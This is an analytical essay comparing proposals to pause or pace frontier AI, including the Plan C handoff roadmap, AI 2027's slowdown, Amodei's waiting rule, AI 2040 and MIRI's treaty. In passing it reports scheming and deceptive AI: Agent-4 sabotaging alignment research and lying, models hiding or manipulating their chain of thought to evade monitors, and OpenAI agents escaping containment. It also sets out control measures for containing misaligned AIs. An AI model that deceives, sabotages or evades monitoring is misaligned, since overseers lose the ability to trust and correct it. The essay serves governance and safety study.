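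Greenblatt's other reply is that people won't stay in charge by default. As AI takes over more of the research and people fall behind, a company that never decides to hand over will end up doing so anyway, with less preparation and with models more capable than it needed. He thinks companies will probably put off handoff because it sounds frightening, while continuing to build more powerful models, which sounds less frightening but is more dangerous. This is a good argument against drifting into handoff but a weaker one against governments stopping the race, and Greenblatt himself says that more time would be much better than a rushed handoff.

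AI may also be unable to do this kind of research. If ordinary machine-learning experiments were enough to solve alignment, funders could pay people to do them now. Much of the missing work seems to be conceptual, and AI is weakest where its answers are hard to grade. Greenblatt aims for AI with judgement about as good as that of the best human experts. Those experts disagree strongly, but he guesses that such judgement would be enough, because fast AIs could pursue several approaches at once and settle many of the disagreements by experiment.

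Greenblatt and Larsen would also train models in conceptual reasoning, for example by having them rediscover unpublished research. A weaker model might then be good enough for handoff, which would bring Min-H forward and leave more of the lead for everything else. But they acknowledge that this is capability research and could speed up AI progress in general. A model that reasons better about philosophy and strategy may also be better at scheming, or at helping someone seize power. The training is worth the risk only if it improves safety work much more than it improves these other skills.

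Handing over early also removes other chances to avoid a catastrophe. If a company gives control to schemers one month into its pause, people lose the following months, in which the rival might have had a setback or two governments might have reached an agreement. A calculation that compares only the total risk of each plan leaves out this loss, because it treats a catastrophe in the first month as no worse than one in the sixth. The loss is a reason to delay the handover for longer than the speed of the AIs would suggest.

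The plan assumes that the company's leaders are responsible, but even a successful handoff could fail if they ignored unwelcome advice from the AIs. The AIs might tell them to slow down, and the leaders might order them to go as fast as possible. Greenblatt gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent risk of takeover, than a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk. An honest AI might also tell staff that their employer had been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train the honesty out.

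An AI that reliably follows one group's instructions gives that group enormous power, and the roadmap lists taking over the world among the ways a company might stop its competitors. Greenblatt leaves open whom the AIs should obey, but suggests they could answer to a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government.

An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, argues almost the opposite, that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs because AIs are likely to be wiser and more virtuous. It also argues that these AIs should change their values as they reflect on moral arguments. This would avoid giving a few people an obedient superintelligence, but if the AIs' reflection went wrong, people might have no way to correct it. Greenblatt thinks AIs that pursue good outcomes directly are substantially riskier than AIs that stay corrigible and leave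 people's options open. He is surely right about a hurried handoff, since the company would have had only a few months to find out what the AIs valued.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

A year before the roadmap, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described a late pause in a fictional scenario. An American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when it finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. The safety team wants to stop using the model. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027, the public is furious, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do. From there the story has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

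The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins at roughly the capability level at which Greenblatt and Larsen would pause. Greenblatt puts the level needed for handoff somewhat above what the scenario calls a superhuman AI researcher, which OpenBrain reaches in August. But OpenBrain slows down because it has caught its model, Agent-4, misbehaving and the public has found out. It would have had no reason to slow down if Agent-4 had hidden its aims a little better, whereas a company following the roadmap would pause at Min-H even if its model had never misbehaved.

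OpenBrain first prevents the copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts directly, and shuts the model down only after outside researchers have helped to prove that it was lying. Older models then carry on the research. The company trains a replacement, Safer-1, which is less capable but whose reasoning people can follow. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 could make it only 20 times as fast. Under the roadmap, the company would instead keep the capability it had and try to make its AI trustworthy.

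By December, the two-month lead is gone. OpenBrain stays in the race because the president has used the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing it. Those companies have to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's new model makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40 percent.

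The company therefore spends about four months without a model as powerful as Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the other ending, where it arrives in December 2027. This delay is twice the original lead. The government provides the extra time, so this is closer to Plan B than to Plan C, but the delay is much shorter than the one to three years Greenblatt gives Plan B.

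Things turn out fairly well, but only just. In April, some of the alignment team beg for more time and don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. AIs have written most of the safety case for the superintelligent model and most of its tests, and nobody on the team can be sure that nothing was missed. The model happens to be aligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending by asking what would most likely keep people in control from that starting point, so its success isn't evidence that such a slowdown would work. They don't recommend it as a plan, though they think slowing down is better than racing.

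At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changed two of the story's assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and the new scenario no longer assumes that the company could simply shut Agent-4 down. Greenblatt would leave about a month for the AIs after handoff, so without government help, a company in OpenBrain's position would have no time left for the pause itself.

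## Pausing before a new model helps build the next: proposals from the AI companies

Greenblatt and Larsen think a company should save most of its lead for one long pause. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a series of short waits instead. Whenever a company finished a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. He made the proposal four months after employees of the leading companies jointly asked for a way to slow down.

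### From the July letter to the November essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They weren't asking for one yet, so they had no need to say what should trigger it or how long it should last.

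A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter as a company, but expected pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future," according to its statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz thought the preparation had to start well before then, because otherwise companies and governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to do so by much worse means.

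By September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had written in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Internal results led him to expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building better ones. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

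OpenAI was meanwhile automating its research as fast as it could. That same weekend it published an account of how its agents were speeding up the work, which Kahn (2026) covers in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he wasn't claiming this acceleration was the right choice for researchers collectively, which puts OpenAI in the position of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

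In his first essay, which followed on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face made him worry about what more capable agents would do if they were just as misaligned. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

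Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

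Parekh (2026) recalls in the newsletter post *AI* that rival chief executives Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented, and officials in Washington then called the idea a hoax. Agreeing was easy at that point because Amodei did not put numbers on his proposals until the second essay.

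That essay, on November 30, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It had five parts:

- Companies would assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Evaluators working inside each company would check that its safety practices were adequate and that it followed them.
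- Companies would observe a waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones.
- The government would pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

### What the waiting rule covers

Amodei's waiting period is meant to limit how fast AI improves itself, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). He thinks RSI comes in degrees and that people are wrong to treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At the low end, Anthropic has for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI," each model would build its successor without anyone intervening in the process or understanding it. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that any company would be unwise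 to allow it.

A law has to draw a line between these extremes. Banning all help from AI would stop a lot of harmless work, but if the law banned only full RSI, a company might comply by having one person approve each step. A waiting period avoids the question of how much help is too much, because it applies to any help from the newest model. As Lifland quotes the proposal, it would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and prevent anyone from using that model to make future frontier models more capable.

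Anthropic's own 14-day period starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and Gould and Bostock read the proposed law the same way. The end of training is hard to pin down, because a company can keep training a model for months and produce a series of improved versions. Lifland's estimates assume, generously, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. If only a "significantly" better model counts, a company could try to advance in steps too small to trigger the wait, and someone would have to decide when those steps added up to a new model.

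The company can still use the new model for other things during the wait. Under Anthropic's version, staff may use it for safety and security work, and researchers can use older models to keep developing its successor. Amodei's wording would not stop a company from selling the new model, though a customer who used it to build frontier models would presumably break the rule.

The waiting rule's exemption for security work would let defenders use a new model immediately. This partly answers what Pachocki considers the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, that people need them to defend against other AI. But the exemption for safety research makes the rule easier to get around. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains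 a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to building the early AI assistants. A team could do work like this during the wait and honestly call it safety research. Evaluators inside the company, whom Amodei regards as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, could at least see what staff were using the model for.

The wait of 60 to 90 days is a tentative starting figure that a qualified agency could increase substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction. He also argues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. This is a reason to have a wait, but it would support 30 or 200 days as well as 60. A practical reason for a figure in this range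 is that a company that waited much longer by itself could lose its place among the leading American companies.

### Two successors, with and without the wait

Suppose a company finishes Model 1 on day 0. Its researchers have been using an older model, Model 0, and with it they would take 180 days to develop each new model. They would work 1.5 times as fast with Model 1 as with Model 0, and 1.5 times as fast with Model 2 as with Model 1.

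Without a waiting period, they start using Model 1 immediately and finish Model 2 after 120 days (180 ÷ 1.5). With Model 2's help, they finish Model 3 in another 80 days, on day 200.

With a 60-day wait, they use Model 0 for the first 60 days and get through 60 of the 180 days' work. They then switch to Model 1 and do the remaining 120 days' work in 80 days, so Model 2 is ready on day 140. They have to keep using Model 1 for the next 60 days, which gets them halfway to Model 3. They then switch to Model 2 and finish Model 3 in another 40 days, on day 240.

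| Length of wait | Model 2 ready | Model 3 ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 200 |
| 14 days | Day 125 | Day 209 |
| 60 days | Day 140 | Day 240 |
| 90 days | Day 150 | Day 260 |

A 60-day wait therefore delays each generation by only 20 days, because the researchers keep working with a model that is two thirds as useful as the new one. In general, if a new model makes research g times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of w days delays the next generation by w × (1 − 1/g) days. If the new model is barely better, there is almost no delay. If it triples the speed of research, a 60-day wait causes a 40-day delay. The delay is therefore largest when progress is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a delay.

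The formula stops working once researchers can finish a successor within the waiting period. At that point, a new model would never help build its immediate successor, because the company could only use models at least 60 days old. The company could still advance very quickly, but it couldn't go through a series of generations in a few weeks, with each model building the next.

Forecasts that cover the whole acceleration give larger total delays because each model generation adds its own delay. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that if the 60-to-90-day rule took effect in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting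 model, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Who could block a model

The waiting period ends on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone learns during it. The government could hold a model back for longer only by using a separate power in Amodei's outline. Before training a frontier model or using it internally, a company would have to assess the risks from its alignment, monitoring and security. Government or licensed testers would then examine the model. If it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, training or internal use. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, so that they couldn't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

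*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Congress would have to pass a law giving it that power.

Lifland supports the blocking power but expects officials and companies to disagree about how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle the question. He still prefers the blocking power to trusting each company to weigh the public's risk against its own benefit.

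He and Amodei differ more over how to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei is open to limits on the computing power used for research, but he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because that would give companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland's group prefers the limit on computing power. An inspector could measure computing power more easily than the adequacy of a safeguard, which is a large advantage while the tests are poor. But as Amodei's argument implies, a company under a fixed limit wouldn't be allowed to go faster if it made its models safer.

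### OpenAI's position: show that it is safe first

Pachocki would make further scaling depend on evidence. He wants the companies' voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to develop into safety standards that a company must meet before it continues scaling. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal in their essay of November 30. According to Lotz, they wanted shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on superintelligence that would change over time.

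Under Amodei's waiting rule, a company with weak evidence of safety could start using its new model for research on day 91 unless the government stepped in. Under Pachocki's rule, that company would have to wait until it had better evidence, possibly for years, but a company with excellent evidence on the first day wouldn't have to wait at all. Amodei's idea of blocking models with inadequate safeguards is close to Pachocki's rule, so the two men disagree less than their headline proposals suggest.

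OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but it depends on what counts as evidence, and Pachocki describes a serious problem with the evidence OpenAI relies on most. OpenAI's researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They avoid rewarding or penalising that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

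He hopes that researchers can fix the method or combine it with monitors that look inside the network. Until they do, the evidence that models are safe may get weaker as the models improve. A company that had promised to wait for good evidence would then have to stop, or persuade itself that weaker evidence was enough. A fixed wait is cruder, but a company can't shorten it by writing a more persuasive safety case.

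### When Amodei would support a full stop

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. During the waiting period, a company pauses one use of one model and continues its other work, so the company as a whole only slows down.

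Häggström compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after the second he changed the figure to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. His comparison is fair if nobody can find out where the edge is while the car is moving. Amodei believes that researchers can find out, because they can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong.

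Amodei opposes a general halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it lost that last belief. This is a weak trigger because it depends on the people who run the company changing their minds, and no particular test result would oblige them to.

He is much more willing to pause individual models. Besides postponing its next pre-training run, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Amodei's proposed law would let the government impose delays like these on every frontier company.

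His opposition to a general halt is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would back one if well-resourced labs in several countries did the same. He may think the other labs will never agree, but his remark about AI's benefits suggests he wouldn't want a long pause even if they did.

### The cost of going first

Amodei recommends a pause of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted a pause of only 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race and satisfy investors. In the worked example, a company whose rivals didn't wait at all would lose 40 days over two generations if it waited 60 days, and nine if it waited 14. The rivals are certainly using AI to help build their next models. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin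 (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei thinks a company can still influence the others by going first. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to be hired. Other companies would then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

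Embedded evaluators are a mildly encouraging precedent. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry. But letting evaluators in is much easier for a company than keeping its best model out of its own research, so rivals may be slower to copy the waiting period.

Häggström rejects this calculation. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He supports what its advocates call SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies defending it. Amodei's 14 days won't satisfy anyone on Häggström's side of that debate, because Anthropic chose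 a wait it could bear.

### China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Gould and Bostock get a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait. That would use up about a third of a 12-month American lead over China, or more than two thirds of a 6-month one, though an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat.

Amodei's answer is to slow China by tightening controls on chips, and he backs three bills that would do so. He also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about much else but agrees on this. The numbers support their view for a wait of 60 days, but a much longer one could use up the whole lead.

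Lifland thinks that Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which would probably need an agreement with China, and he thinks an American pause would help to get one by showing China that the United States was serious. Amodei's plan does include coordination with China, though he wouldn't delay the American rules for it. He also welcomed the hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents.

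### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would shield it from competition. Amodei's 2026 proposals raise the same suspicion, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators, while a new competitor might struggle to.

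Amodei would protect small companies mainly by applying the law only to developers at or near the frontier. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness. Established companies often want regulation to prevent both.

The waiting period may even put the leader at a disadvantage. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law used the same test, a company that was catching up could immediately use a new model to help build its successor, as long as the new model was no better than the best existing one. In the worked example, the leader's pursuers would gain 20 days on it with every generation. Sacks's complaint is therefore more convincing about the testing requirements than about the wait.

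### Is 90 days long enough?

Häggström calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits would then add up to 84 days. This is generous, as he says, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the formula above would give a total delay of 28 days.

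Lifland is more positive about the 14 days, which he calls non-negligible and useful as practice. He calls the 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants a longer period. Amodei allows for longer waits in both cases, since Anthropic may lengthen its own and an agency could extend the legal one.

Gould and Bostock find that the waiting period wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of roughly six months, and a two-year delay a wait of about a year. With a wait that long, a company would be doing its research with models several generations old.

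## Halting for ten years or until safety is shown: AI 2040 and MIRI

Some people want governments to secure much more time than a waiting period could give. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence by ten years. MIRI wants every country to stop working towards superintelligence now and not resume until people know how to build it safely.

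### How the delay works

The scenario describes what its authors think should happen, not what they expect. AI Futures Project says companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the two governments reach a deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After a series of alarming models in the late 2020s, an American president concludes that the government has no control while the race continues, and offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

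Because neither country trusts the other, inspectors trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. All development apparently stops temporarily at the start, judging by a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's announcement.

From the early 2030s, ordinary companies train stronger models in these data centres, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The companies must be open about "everything but the model weights," as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Most progress comes from adding chips. AI 2040 prefers this to better algorithms, partly because a secret project could copy an algorithm but would still be short of chips.

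In the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. This pause lasts about five years, during which billions of AIs work on alignment. (Alexander says about ten years, but that doesn't fit his own dates.) Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story. If the trusted AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, he would give them that long.

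### Why pause at the level of top experts

AI 2040 argues that people could keep AIs of this level under control even if some were misaligned. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search anyone entering or leaving. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander doesn't think any of this would contain a superintelligence.

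These AIs would also be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might partly work on them, and clever enough to do research that people can't. The Plan C roadmap has a company pause at a similar level, but for months instead of years.

One commenter found it hard to believe that, in a world with millions of human-level AIs, people would still be choosing whether to hand over power ten years later. Someone replied that if control didn't work at that level of capability, the pause would have to come at a lower one. That is sensible, but somebody has to notice that control isn't working before it fails badly. OpenAI's agents got out twice in 2026, and they were presumably weaker than the AIs in this plan. But OpenAI was repairing its defences in the middle of a race, while the governments in the scenario have years to build theirs.

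### Why about ten years

Kokotajlo argues for a pause of years rather than months in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Because a misaligned AI may hide its aims, researchers can't simply run the system, see what goes wrong and fix it. He also expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. Each safety measure may also take extra time or computing power.

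He doubts that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest, aligned, human-level AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years. Most of the decade would therefore be spent developing trustworthy AI assistants. The estimate depends heavily on how hard that is, which he admits nobody knows.

Alexander explains why the authors don't ask for a fifty-year halt. The agreement might collapse first: the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project using chips that inspectors missed might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university could train a dangerous AI with its own hardware, inspectors would have little hope of finding everyone who tried. Meanwhile, people would still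 face wars and engineered pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent.

If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, though the dangers of a long pause would remain. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give the plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, slightly above the range that Timewell reported. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

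### What MIRI would stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, drafts a treaty to prevent this. The United States and China would lead it, and its rules would eventually apply everywhere.

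The main limits are on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without asking.

Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

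Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be fatal. They also expected the limits to become less strict in practice as better methods got more out of the same computing power.

### Why MIRI sets no date

The treaty would have unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk a lot compared with racing. But experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and five years might not be enough. Governments that prepare for a long halt can end it early if the problem turns out to be easy, whereas those that prepare for a short one will have to negotiate an extension if the problem is hard, just as companies are getting ready to start again.

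They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments can prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A single, internationally monitored project is ready to continue the work cautiously.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly define a halt as lasting until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophic risk, and they say this could take decades. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has gone more than eighty years since the first atomic bomb without a large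 nuclear war, and they think another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough."

The conditions are hard to test. Researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems, because the treaty would prevent anyone from building stronger ones. A long record of success with weak models would be encouraging, but MIRI itself argues that the hardest problems appear at high levels of capability, where people may not survive a failure. To end the halt, someone would eventually have to decide that the theory was good enough.

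### Why MIRI won't wait for a warning

Anthropic, Greenblatt and the AI 2040 team would all let AI become considerably more capable before their main pause. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a company that waits for the right moment to pause may miss it.

They also want to halt development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. Until such a model exists, inspectors mainly need to prevent large training runs. Once it exists, they also have to control who runs it and for what purpose, which is much more intrusive. An AI that could automate research would be especially hard to control, because it could find algorithms that make up for the missing hardware. Waiting also gives companies time to spread more chips around the world and governments time to build secret data centres.

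In November 2026, a year after the draft treaty appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. If models at that threshold count as able to speed up AI research substantially, then by this argument a ban on training alone would no longer be enough, and governments would need some of the intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

They don't trust AI to do the alignment research during a short pause either, because the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, has a related worry about AI 2040. He expects that people and AIs working together will settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, and he doubts that people would listen.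 But he thinks trying the plan might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which he believes has a chance.

The best argument against stopping early came from the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI had paused in 2023. Larsen answered that AI 2040 lets AI reach expert level before the long pause. MIRI can't give that answer. It can only say that researchers would have more time for theory and for studying existing models, and that what they'd learn from more dangerous systems isn't worth the risk of building them. Whether that is right depends on how close those systems are to being uncontrollable, which MIRI says nobody can measure.

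### What a leading company should do first

Neither proposal can begin until governments act, which may take years. In the meantime, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks companies should set up divisions to build the equipment that would let rival countries check each other's data centres. He expects the first hardware to cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. AI 2040 also favours limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public.

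Other steps need a government, which could, for example, require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. None of this calls for the leading company to stop unilaterally. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the Plan C roadmap for a company whose government does nothing.

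Scher and colleagues say the companies face a collective action problem, and think any solution must cover every relevant company and government. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. If a single American company paused alone, its rivals would catch up even sooner, because its domestic competitors are so close behind.

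Their treaty would bind states, so a company would have no obligations under it until its own government signed. They suggest that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures, which a company could support immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that whoever builds superintelligence would die along with everyone else. A company that believed this would have no selfish reason to continue, even if it feared losing the race, though stopping alone wouldn't save anyone.

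### If the agreement breaks down

AI 2040 lets computing power grow while holding back software, which could leave the world with a very large overhang. Tom Davidson calls this overhang "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. If the process would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

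How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. Davidson points out that if extinction was already 99 percent likely, a faster race can hardly make things worse. If it was only 10 percent likely, a deal that breaks down could be much more dangerous than no deal at all.

The scenario's answer is to make each country able to destroy the other's computing power. The US puts its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. If either country cheats, both lose the new hardware and the world returns to roughly where it was before the deal.

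Davidson doubts that either country would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Hesitating for a few days could be too long. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm terrifying.

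*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on LessWrong, adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before it comes to that. In one episode, the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a Chinese company's new training method. A country is unlikely to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms, and China may not believe that it needs a deal. A co-author of the scenario replied that openness plus mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas for governing it. This reply defends the arrangement once it exists, but doesn't explain why two governments that distrust each other would agree to it.

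Davidson would instead start by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to scrap chips they already had. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, from the scenario's own team, says a version that mainly limits computing power is worth exploring and might be easier to enforce. The drawback is that a secret project can steal better software much more easily than hardware.

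MIRI's treaty would stop large training runs without destroying the chips, so Scher and colleagues admit that a country could resume training quickly. A government that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let others remove its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake seems unlikely to agree to that, so the clause relies on the threat that other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

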